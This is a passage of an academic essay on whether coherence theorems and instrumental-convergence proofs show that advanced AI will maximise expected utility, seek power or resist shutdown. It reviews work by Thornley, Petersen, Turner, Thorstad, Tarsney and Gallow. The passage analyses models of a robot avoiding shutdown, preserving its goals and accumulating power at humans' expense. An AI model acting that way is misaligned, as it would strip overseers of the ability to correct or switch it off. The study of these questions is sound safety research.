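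This pump rules out cyclic preferences, but preferences can fail to be transitive without forming a cycle, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. For example, an agent could prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between A and C. Mongin describes Gustafsson's attempt to cover such cases by replacing the options with lotteries. Gustafsson's book gives money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

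Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to connecting loss with expected utility directly. In the theorem, each policy has one number for each possible state of the world. If the robot acts, it gets 10 when the action is good and −10 when it is bad, written (10, −10). Staying off gives (0, 0), and acting half-heartedly gives, say, (4, −6). Neither of the other two policies beats half-hearted action in both states, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them does, with an average of (5, −5). No probability makes half-hearted action the best choice either. If the action is more likely to be bad than good, staying off is better. Otherwise, acting fully is at least as good as staying off and better than acting half-heartedly.

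By the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probability to every state. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in each state. An undominated policy lies on the outer edge of the set of points, where a straight line (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) touches the set, and the slope of that line gives the probabilities. The proof doesn't apply to an agent that can't compare two outcomes, because such an agent doesn't have a single utility for each outcome to use as a coordinate.

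### The dispute over "coherence theorems"

Thornley used these facts to argue that AI safety researchers had been citing nonexistent theorems for about fifteen years. He defined a coherence theorem as a theorem that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. None of the theorems the researchers cited establishes this. The representation theorems are not about dominated strategies, Dutch book arguments are about beliefs, and the complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pump arguments do support the axioms, but they require substantive assumptions about how agents choose, so their conclusions are not theorems.

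He traced the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, which claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result from the absence of vulnerabilities. Omohundro had ignored completeness and so mistook the absence of cycles for transitivity.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, replied that the theorems exist and are plainly about coherence. He compared denying this to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because Arrow's theorem has assumptions. He also thought completeness "quite reasonable" and asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent, useful system that lacked it.

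Another commenter suggested three: a system that would need too much computation to compare every pair of options, one that copies the incomplete preferences of humans, and one trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. The last is the weakest, because always choosing to do nothing may be a preference for doing nothing. The first two are more plausible, though they don't show that such systems would keep their gaps as they became more capable.

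Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* was one of Thornley's targets, tried to supply the missing step. He argued that if an agent can't compare two goods, he could swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object because it has no preference either way. In his view, this step and the complete class theorem together give a coherence theorem.

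Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Thornley both accepted as a theorem that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must either act as if it maximises expected utility or follow a dominated strategy. They disagreed about whether leaving out completeness when describing the result in English was a serious error. Either way, the argument needs some reason to expect completeness, and Yudkowsky's swap is the obvious candidate.

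### A money pump for incomplete preferences

The money pump comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Let A be the Fabergé egg, A− the same egg minus a dollar, and B the wedding album. The agent prefers A to A− but can't compare B with either. It starts with A, can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A−. It has no preference against either swap, so it may make both and end up with A− when it could have kept A.

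The agent may also not make both swaps. Each of the diner's steps towards the loss followed from a preference, but this agent could refuse either swap without going against any preference. Thornley proposes a policy that ensures it refuses one: if I previously turned down some option X, I will not choose any option I like strictly less than X. An agent that has given up A for B will keep B when offered A−.

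The proof that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can take A or move on to a choice between B and C. The policy forbids B or C only if that option is worse than A. It can therefore force the agent to act against its preferences only if it forbids both options, or if it forbids B and leaves C, which the agent likes less than B. In the first case both options are worse than A. In the second, B is worse than A and C is worse than B, so by transitivity C is also worse than A. Either way, an agent that foresaw this would have taken A instead of moving on.

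A commenter found that the policy's original wording was too strict. Suppose the agent turns down X for a gamble that looks better, and the gamble goes badly. Someone now offers X−, which is slightly worse than X but much better than what the agent has. The original policy forbids this sensible trade. Thornley amended it to apply only when no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down X. The agent may then end up with X− when it could have had X, but because of bad luck rather than its preferences.

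The requirement that the agent know the offers in advance is harder to repair. Thornley later became less sure that this requirement is reasonable for predicting what advanced AI will do. But complete preferences wouldn't fully protect the agent either, because an agent that gives up A expecting to be offered something better can be wrong about the offer.

Remembering what one has passed up is a better defence for an agent with gaps in its preferences than for one with cyclic preferences, who could adopt the same policy but would have to act against a preference to follow it. In the simple pump, the diner holding onion would have to refuse mushroom minus a penny despite preferring it, whereas the agent with the album has no preference to override.

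### Gustafsson's defence of completeness

Gustafsson denies that a choice should depend on the past in this way. He accepts Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the agent holds B, whether it could have kept A is irrelevant, so swapping B for A− can't be irrational. Yet swapping A for B and then B for A− is irrational as a whole. Gustafsson assumes that an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice, so he concludes that swapping A for B was irrational.

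The resulting rule is to take A rather than move on to a choice between A− and B. With it, Gustafsson can construct a longer money pump in which an agent with incomplete preferences has to make each losing choice.

Thornley's response depends on a difference between what philosophers and AI researchers are trying to prove. Gustafsson wants to show that rationality requires complete preferences, whereas the coherence argument is meant to predict that advanced AI systems will have them. That prediction requires a different form of separability, which assumes that such systems will in fact ignore the options they have passed up. Any system that follows Thornley's policy is a counterexample to that assumption, and it has an incentive to follow the policy because the policy protects it from exploitation.

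Another objection is to the precautionary rule itself. Suppose I can't compare apples and bananas. I can have a banana now, or move on to a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana. Gustafsson's rule tells me to take the banana now, in case I pick the worse banana later. But I will be the one choosing, and I can pick the apple. A commenter on Thornley's post suspected that the rule seems attractive because we are treating the apple and the banana as equally good. If they were, a small risk of ending up with the worse banana would be enough reason to take the banana now.

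I find the objection persuasive within its limits, but Gustafsson could reply by pointing to the problems with agents that stick to plans, which he discusses in a section of his book. For the prediction about AI, however, the burden of proof is on those who say that a capable system could not use its memory.

### A formal version of the policy

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the policy into a precise rule and proves that the rule works in a wide range of cases. Petersen builds on Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive. They need only be Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of "at least as good as" judgments contains a strict preference. Bradley's choice rule, Strong Maximality, first eliminates every option that the agent likes less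 than some other option. It then eliminates any option that the agent finds exactly as good as an eliminated one.

Petersen adds a condition for choices over time and calls the result Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent must pick a currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan strictly beat at an earlier point. The condition only breaks ties, so it never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

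The goal is an agent that never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain. The alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested a simpler policy: trade only for something strictly better than what one has. This blocks the pump above but misses some gains. If the agent can swap A for B and then B for A+, an improved version of A, it will refuse the first swap and never reach A+. An agent following Petersen's rule sees that A is worse than A+ and makes the first swap. It may then keep B or take A+, and neither choice is dominated.

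Petersen proves that the rule works for agents that choose a plan without asking whether they will stick to it, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what they plan to do afterwards. He does not need this restriction for agents that predict their own later choices. Those agents do need the rule's extra condition, because Strong Maximality alone is not enough for them. Agents that bind themselves to their original plan are the easiest case, because they never carry out a plan that looked worse at the start.

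These results refute the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to dominated strategies. They don't show that real systems will follow such a rule, and they assume that the agent can work through its decision tree.

### Does the agent end up with complete preferences anyway?

If the agent passes up A for B and then refuses A−, it looks from outside as if it prefers B to A−. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, noted that an agent following Thornley's policy for long enough would look as if it had complete preferences, so the gaps in its internal preferences would make no difference to anyone dealing with it. One reply was that an agent that has chosen A over B must afterwards act as if it prefers A to B−, but need not prefer A to B, or to an improved B. A wide enough range of past choices would close every gap, but that could take a very long time or never happen.

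Petersen calls this process trammelling. He argues that it doesn't occur when the agent knows its decision tree, because several plans are acceptable at the start and picking one doesn't make the others unacceptable. His example is a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay.

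Some trammelling is possible when the agent discovers choices it had never considered, but Petersen proves a limit on it. No trammelling occurs if the discoveries involve only outcomes the agent already knew about. For discoveries that include new outcomes, the result assumes that chance plays no part and that all outcomes can be divided into classes, so that the agent can compare outcomes within a class but not between classes. The agent's choice then always remains arbitrary among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. For example, if the classes are eggs and albums, the agent can still choose either the best egg or the best album, however many choices it has made.

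*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, had argued that agents with gaps in their preferences do play dominated strategies. They note that such an agent has no ordinary utility function, because if it prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either, anchovy would need the same utility as both. In the discussion of Petersen's post, Wentworth treated such an agent as a committee whose members could gain by trading with each other. He suggested that a single agent with the same preferences would commit in advance to act as the trading committee would, though he had not worked through the mathematics.

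For example, a coin toss might decide whether the agent will choose between A+ and B or between A and B+, where each plus marks an improvement too small to make the agent prefer that option to the other. If the agent picks at random both times, it gets each of the four outcomes with probability 1/4. If it commits to taking the improved option, it gets A+ half the time and B+ half the time. Its chance of getting some version of A is still one half, but it now always gets the improved version of whichever item it receives, so it should prefer the commitment.

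| If heads | If tails | Survives Petersen's rule? | Possible complete preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | A | Yes | Any egg over any album |
| B | B+ | Yes | Any album over any egg |
| A+ | B+ | Yes | A and B equally good |
| B | A | No | None |

Every surviving plan is one that an agent with complete preferences might have chosen. Wentworth objected that Petersen's rule only moves the trammelling to the beginning, where the agent somehow picks a plan and then behaves as if it had the matching complete preferences.

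Petersen replied that we can't attribute those preferences to the agent, because it might pick differently next time. Offered A, A+ and B, it may take B today and A+ tomorrow. We also can't say that it is indifferent between A+ and B, because by the same test it would be indifferent between A and B, and so between A and A+, which it is not.

I think both are right about different things. Over many fresh starts, the agent does not behave like any one agent with complete preferences, but within a single known plan it may be indistinguishable from one. The difference matters for proposals that would use preferential gaps to make an AI accept shutdown, because they must specify which kind of gap they rely on.

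### Any behaviour maximises something

So far, the outcomes have been eggs, albums and slices of pizza. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) asks what happens if utility can depend on an agent's whole history. Take any policy π, and define

u(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one π would take, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent following π always gets a utility of 1, the highest possible, so it maximises expected utility. This is true even of a robot that only twitches. The construction strengthens AI Impacts' observation about single histories, because it covers what an agent would do in every situation.

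The same issue came up between Yudkowsky and Thornley. Yudkowsky objected that pointing to agents with incomplete preferences was like pointing to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley replied that we can represent a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. If a rock counts as an expected utility maximiser, we can't infer much about how dangerous an agent is from the fact that it maximises expected utility.

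The triviality objection also affects the dispute over incomplete preferences. One commenter defended the coherence argument by saying that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, so an agent that remembers what it has passed up is just another utility maximiser. This is true if "A− after giving up A" counts as a different outcome from "A−". But if we may always divide outcomes this finely, until they are whole histories, Shah's construction makes every agent coherent and the coherence argument gives us no predictions. If outcomes are just eggs and albums, expected utility rules out a good deal of behaviour, but no theorem shows that the agent's preferences must be complete.

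Thornley points out that how we should expect an agent to behave depends on what it cares about. We should expect an agent that keeps paying to trade ice creams in a circle to change its behaviour if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades.

To avoid this danger, Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that it would be irrational to care whether one could have kept A, so "A− after giving up A" is the same outcome as A−. This may be a good rule for a theory of rationality, but it is less useful for predicting AI behavior, because training determines what a system cares about and could produce concerns that Gustafsson considers irrational.

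Requiring a Markov reward would also exclude some of the history-dependent behaviour that Shah's construction allows. However, Bowling and colleagues showed that a Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, and none of the exploitation arguments here defends it, so anyone who moves from "the agent avoids dominated strategies" to "the agent maximises a Markov reward" has added a premise.

Defenders of the coherence argument can accept much of this and claim less. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) describes a pressure on agents, and allows that an incoherent agent may never face the situations in which it would lose. Another commenter on Thornley's post suggested that maximisers might be a natural kind of agent to find when searching for powerful ones. These are claims about which agents training will produce. Shah himself thinks there are plausible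 arguments that advanced AI will have goals, but that they are not coherence arguments.

### Will AI avoid exploitation?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument into three claims: that an agent violating any of the axioms can be exploited, that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, and that knowing such AI maximises expected utility would help us predict its behaviour. He rejects the argument as it stands, but thinks its failures suggest better ways of modelling AI.

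The first claim fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The nearest thing works as follows. Suppose the robot prefers finishing its task (A) to being off (B), and being off to causing a disaster (C). It violates continuity by preferring B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Suppose also that it would pay a penny for A rather than settle for B, so it prefers A−, which is A minus a penny, to B. It follows that

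A− ≻ B ≻ pA + (1 − p)C for every p below 1,

where ≻ means "the robot strictly prefers". The robot will therefore pay the penny to remove a one in ten risk of disaster, or a one in a billion risk. The price stays the same as the risk shrinks towards zero. This may look extravagant, but the robot gets something for its money, so it has not suffered a guaranteed loss.

Bales doubts that advanced AI would have to avoid such behaviour. An AI might, for example, treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad and accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it. Such an AI would not be easy to swindle either. If a stranger promised it infinite value for £100, it could ask whether the stranger was lying and whether there was a better way to use £100 to pursue infinite value.

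One could drop continuity, since some mathematical models of agents do without it, and some do without completeness as well. But a model with fewer axioms may predict less. Bales takes more seriously the option of keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as we remember that it is one.

The case for the second claim is that developers will work hard to make AI capable, and will keep and improve the most capable systems. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, this process should remove exploitability. Bales thinks this claim fails too. The premise that exploitability makes a system less capable is a weak point, since, as Bostrom noted, an agent loses little from an inconsistency that nobody exploits. Habryka made a related point in defence of coherence arguments, that an extremely powerful AI could violate the axioms in some tiny way that never matters. Thornley replied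 that this was not his objection, and that he was disputing the claim that every agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility would follow a dominated strategy in at least some situation. He told another commenter that agents can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that those with many gaps may behave quite differently from maximisers.

Bales recommends using several models of advanced AI, without assuming that expected utility theory must be the right one. He also suggests that, at least sometimes, how we formally model a system's decisions matters less than what goals, if any, the system is likely to develop.

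## Instrumental convergence: proofs that count over possible goals

Even if a coherence argument succeeded, we would not know what a capable robot maximises. In proofs of instrumental convergence, the theorist therefore describes a choice, such as whether the robot stays on, and counts how many of its possible goals favour each option. If most of them favour staying on, we have some reason to expect an unfamiliar robot to resist being switched off. But counting requires a list of possible goals and a way to weigh them, and both depend on how the model divides up the world.

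### Power as average success

The best-known proof comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. It concerns Markov decision processes in which the reward depends only on the agent's current state. Turner and colleagues fix the states and the moves between them, leave the rewards open, and define the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there on average:

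POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

A reward function R assigns a number to every state. V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from state s, given R and the discount factor γ. E averages over a probability distribution over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The remaining sum can grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor (1 − γ)/γ turns it into an average per step.

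Suppose the robot can either switch itself off permanently or stay on and then go to the workshop, the kitchen or the garden, where it remains for good. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Being off has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw, while being on has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

A different distribution can reverse this. If its only reward function gives 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, being off has the most POWER. So Turner and colleagues looked for a claim that would not depend on the choice of distribution.

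### What "most" means

The proofs take a reward function and shuffle which states receive which rewards. The function's orbit is the set of all reward functions this shuffling can produce. "Most" reward functions favour one option over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second. The definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions, which can be shuffled the same way.

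Suppose the robot's four end states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. There are 24 ways to assign them, and the off state gets the 4 in six. In the other 18, a robot that maximizes its long-run average reward stays on.

The proof pairs each reward function that makes being off the best end state with the one you get by swapping the rewards of "off" and "workshop". After the swap, the workshop is best, so the robot stays on. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour staying on as favour being off. Those that favour the kitchen or the garden add to the count for staying on.

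Turner and colleagues use this pairing to prove two main theorems, one of which is about keeping options open. Suppose the futures that can follow one action include a copy, made by swapping pairs of states, of the futures that can follow another. Then, for most reward functions, the action with more futures leads to at least as much POWER and is at least as likely to be optimal. This holds at every discount factor, as long as the agent can enter the regions these actions lead to only by taking one of them, and can't come back from the smaller region.

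The other theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. If one set of long-run behaviours contains a copy of another, the agent tends to end up in the larger set. It therefore tends not to stay forever in any particular state when others are available. Shutdown is a state with no exit, so the agent tends to avoid it. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but dropping its score. Most reward functions still favour avoiding the ghosts, because a dead player is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a living one can reach thousands of other long-run behaviours.

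The robot example needs the theorem about average reward. The theorem about open options requires futures that match step by step, and the robot can be off one step sooner than it can be in the workshop. With uniform rewards, we can work out how much patience matters. The robot stays on if

(1 − γ)·R(on) + γ·M > R(off),

where M is the highest reward among the workshop, kitchen and garden. Because R(off) is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of this is the average of the left-hand side, (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which simplifies to 1/2 + γ/4. A robot that looks only one step ahead is as likely to switch off as to stay on. At γ = 0.5 it stays on for 62.5% of goals, and as γ approaches 1 the figure approaches 75%.

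The definition of "most" here is weak, since even a tie in the vote satisfies it, whereas Arbital's rough test for instrumental convergence requires 90% of goals. Turner and colleagues also warn against chaining majorities. Most reward functions may give A more POWER than B, and most may give B more than C, but these majorities can contain different reward functions, so the full ranking of A over B over C may not hold for most of them.

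### More power can suit fewer goals

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives an example in which the action leading to less POWER is more likely to be optimal, so it is not true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER. In the example, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are independent and uniform, going north is optimal with probability 1/3 and going north-east with probability 2/3.

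One layout that produces these numbers is a row of three rooms. The robot can enter the first room or take a shortcut to the second. From any room it can stay for ever or move on to the next, but it can't go back. A patient robot in the first room can end up in whichever of the three best suits its goal, while a robot in the second can reach only two. But entering the first room makes sense only if that room is the best of the three, which is true for a third of goals. For the rest, the shortcut gets the robot to the best room sooner.

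POWER measures how much reward an agent can expect on average across possible goals, while optimality measures how many of those goals make a given move the best one. The two measures agree at a fork where the routes never rejoin and one route includes a copy of everything the other offers. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common wherever actions are irreversible, and shutdown is an obvious candidate.

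### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition. Roughly, a decision rule is retargetable if changing some parameter, such as its goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger one. In their simplest example, a rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule doesn't maximise anything, but swapping 1 for any other number redirects it from A to B, and five of its six settings lead to B. They prove that retargetable rules lead to the larger set of outcomes for most parameter settings.

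Turner adds that useful ways of training AI are often retargetable, and that the share of settings leading to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. A rule that always chooses A, whatever its parameter, is not retargetable. This exception matters for corrigibility because the theorem would not apply to a robot that obeyed its switch regardless of its other goals, and the proof does not rule out building one.

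Ignorance can also change which states give an agent power. Turner and colleagues imagine a state with an astronomical number of actions. One action leads to one ending, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to the same third ending. An optimal agent can choose among all three, so it has more POWER there than in a neighbouring state with two endings. An agent that has to learn by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. In practice it can reach only one ending, and would have more power in the neighbouring state. So the theorem's ranking of two states can be wrong for a learner even when it is correct for a perfect planner.

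### What counts as a state

The robot stayed on for 75% of goals because the model had three end states with the robot on and one with it off. Suppose the robot can roll to any of nine parking spots before shutting down, and the modeller treats being off in each spot as a separate state. The robot is now on in only three of 12 end states. With independent random rewards, a patient robot stays on for 25% of goals. The theorem is still true but now implies that most reward functions favour shutting down.

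The details of the split matter as well, as these figures for a patient robot with uniform rewards show:

| How the model describes the options | Goals that favour staying on |
|---|---|
| One "off" state | 75% |
| Nine "off" states, and the robot picks one | 25% |
| Nine "off" states, and chance picks one | 86% |
| Nine "off" states that always have the same reward | 75% |
| Nine "off" states the robot can pick from, and it can also idle in each spot while on | 57% |

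If chance picks the spot, being off is worth the average of nine rewards, which is rarely higher than the best of three. If the robot picks, being off is worth the best of the nine, which usually is higher. The informal argument for instrumental convergence leaves open how many "off" states there are, so whether most goals favor being off is an artifact of the formalism unless a further premise determines how to describe being off.

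Thorstad turns this weakness into a dilemma by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can step from any state to any other but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by the theorem most reward functions favour entering it.

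Defenders of the theorem could accept that agents would go to Dreamland. Thorstad argues that the threat would then be easy to remove, because we can tell our AI systems about Dreamland. Or defenders could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but defenders who make it can no longer simply count states, because if a thousand dream states can count as one, we need a reason to count the states outside Dreamland separately.

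Some replies are good, though each adds something to the original argument. One is to divide both sides equally finely. A robot that can park in nine spots while off can presumably park in the same nine while on, which brings the figure in the table back up to 57%. This helps whenever staying on lets the robot do everything it could do by shutting down, and more, but not against Dreamland, which Thorstad can make as large as he likes.

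Another reply is that people build AI systems to affect the world outside the computer, so the systems' goals will probably not distinguish between one dream and another. This seems right to me as a guess about real systems, but it assumes something about what goals are like, and the proof was supposed to work without such an assumption.

Accepting Dreamland also might not make anyone safe. In the model, nothing can disturb an agent in Dreamland, but a real machine counting sheep would need electricity and may have reason to stop people from unplugging it.

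Thorstad also objects to the shuffling itself. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would be a robber if we swapped the two numbers. If blackmail and murder are also options, most ways of shuffling his values favour a crime. This does not make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not shape his values at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to find a reward function that does not reward bad kinds of power-seeking.

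### Sets of lotteries instead of states

In Tarsney's decision trees, every strategy gives the agent some lottery over final outcomes. He describes a position in the tree by the set of lotteries the agent could still bring about, which lets him avoid counting states. A position with a larger set is more powerful, and Tarsney makes "larger" precise in four ways.

He then considers an agent with a random utility function. He assumes that shuffling the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change their probability, that every region of utility functions has positive probability, and that the agent has probability zero of valuing all outcomes equally. Power is weakly convergent if such an agent is always at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely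 convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

| X is more powerful than Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery in Y lies in the interior of the set that X offers | Absolute |
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and more, after we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| Every lottery in Y lies in the interior of X's set after we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

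If X offers everything Y does, choosing X can't leave the agent worse off, and for some goals it leaves the agent better off. The other goals produce ties, which the agent breaks at random, so it chooses X more often. In the interior case there are no ties, because whatever lottery the agent likes best in Y, X has a better one that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money and energy come close to giving this kind of power. An agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get that power.

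Relabelling weakens the result. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery from going up becomes one of the two available from going down, so going down offers more power in this sense. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make the agent more likely to go down.

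On the off switch, Tarsney argues that an agent that no longer exists leaves the world with some lottery over outcomes, which it could presumably also have produced by surviving and doing nothing. Staying on therefore offers everything that being off does, and usually more. Splitting "off" into nine parking spots doesn't change this, provided the robot can produce the same nine outcomes while on.

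This depends on "off" and "on but doing nothing" leading to the same outcomes. If the robot cares whether it obeyed a request to shut down, ignoring the request and then sitting still is a different outcome from obeying. Staying on then no longer lets it reach every outcome that shutting down would, so the earlier problem of how to describe states recurs for outcomes.

### Why no ranking covers every choice

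All four of Tarsney's relations leave some pairs of positions unranked. He proves that this is unavoidable when there are three or more outcomes, because no ranking of all positions can then be even weakly convergent.

In one position, the agent can remove an outcome of its choice, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In the other, it can boost one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each. An agent that is easy to please and values the outcomes at 1, 1 and 0 gets an expected utility of 1 from removing the bad outcome and 4/5 from boosting a good one. An agent that is hard to please and values them at 1, 0 and 0 gets 1/2 from removing a bad outcome and 3/5 from boosting the good one.

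More generally, let the utilities be 1, m and 0. Removing the worst outcome gives an expected utility of (1 + m)/2 and boosting the best gives (3 + m)/5, so removing is better when m is above 1/3. Tarsney's conditions allow a distribution in which nearly every agent is easy to please, with m above 1/3, and another in which nearly every agent is hard to please, with m below 1/3. Whichever position we rank higher, nearly every agent will choose the other position under one of these distributions.

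A POWER-style average does rank the two. With independent uniform utilities, removing has an average value of 0.625 and boosting 0.6. But the ranking reverses if most agents are hard to please. Tarsney concludes that a notion of power that uses no information about goals will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

He thinks the theory is more useful when an agent has a chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No utility maximiser could be in a better position. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries. An agent might still decline it if seeking it required large sacrifices, or if the alternative were already very good. The theory predicts much less in a world where many agents hold each other in check, because near-absolute power isn't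 available there and every attempt to gain power closes off some options.

Tarsney also considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. If such a dislike can be strong enough, no goal is absolutely convergent. He suspects that the weaker results may still hold, since someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect a dislike of power than a love of it. But AI developers have some influence over an agent's goals, and can try to make the dislike more likely.

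### Choosing once and choosing again

Gallow uses similar tools in *Instrumental Divergence* but is more sceptical. Gallow assigns a random desirability to each "world", a complete way things might turn out. The desirabilities are independent, have the same average, and are distributed symmetrically around it. In the main model, a world includes which act the agent chose, so no two acts can lead to the same world. The worlds that staying on can lead to therefore never include all those that shutting down can lead to.

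It follows that in a one-shot decision, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. The robot therefore prefers staying on to shutting down exactly half the time. The earlier figure was 75% because the robot could choose where to go after staying on. If chance instead sends it to the workshop, the kitchen or the garden, staying on is worth the average of three random numbers, and that average is higher than the number for being off half the time.

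Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance when there are three or more acts and desires are normally distributed. Averaging over many worlds pulls an act's expected utility towards the middle, which makes the act less likely to rank first. Suppose the robot can shut down, with a single certain result, or choose either of two gambles that each lead to one of three worlds with equal probability. Shutting down is now the most likely single choice, preferred for about 38% of goals, compared with about 31% for each gamble. Gallow similarly observes that keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life.

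But the one-shot model doesn't let an agent prepare for later decisions. Bostrom's list consists largely of things an agent acquires now and uses later, once it has decided what to do with them. Without a later decision, money is just another feature of a world, and a random agent is as likely to dislike it as to like it. It would therefore be surprising if the model showed a bias towards resources.

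Gallow also studies sequences of decisions, where a bias towards keeping options open reappears. In one example, the agent is offered a different prize each day and can take it or wait for the next. With five prizes, the first is best for only a fifth of goals, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 80%. The bias appears both in agents that commit to a plan and in agents that predict their own later choices.

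But an option that leads to more choices can also put the agent's survival at risk. Suppose the agent can take a safe option and end the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more later decisions, so an agent that commits to a plan and has random desires is, other things being equal, much more likely to pull the trigger than to take the safe option. Gallow adds that killing all humans might reduce an agent's choices, since other people tend to present us with decisions.

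A bias can also be real but unimportant. As Gallow points out, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

### Would an agent keep its goals?

Of the items on Bostrom's list, keeping one's goals gets the most support from Gallow's analysis. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two worlds, while changing them leads to a single other world. If the desirabilities of all three worlds are independent and identically distributed, the agent keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

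Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it hasn't failed to take the means to any goal it has. For example, a chess robot that stops caring about chess isn't irrational when it stops playing.

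In Gallow's model, the agent chooses whether to change its desires while it still has the old ones, and it evaluates the future by those. This suggests a reply to the timing objection. If the chess robot wants chess to continue and can foresee that pressing a button will end its interest in chess, pressing the button is a poor means to what it wants when it presses. The objection is stronger when a goal lapses without the agent deciding to drop it, or when the goal concerns only what the agent is doing now. So the argument for goal preservation needs the premise that an agent's present goals are about the future and govern its decisions about changing them. Many goals that people would give an AI, such as running a factory for a year, meet that condition.

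### From useful to catastrophic

These results do not show that a robot that avoids being switched off would also disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Thorstad objects that shutdown avoidance explains why we might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower us, but not why it would try. An agent with high POWER is in a good position to achieve its goals, but those goals might be harmless, such as saving the whales or drinking green tea.

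One agent's power need not come at another's expense either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict requires agents that want different things and won't give way, so a model of it needs more than one agent.

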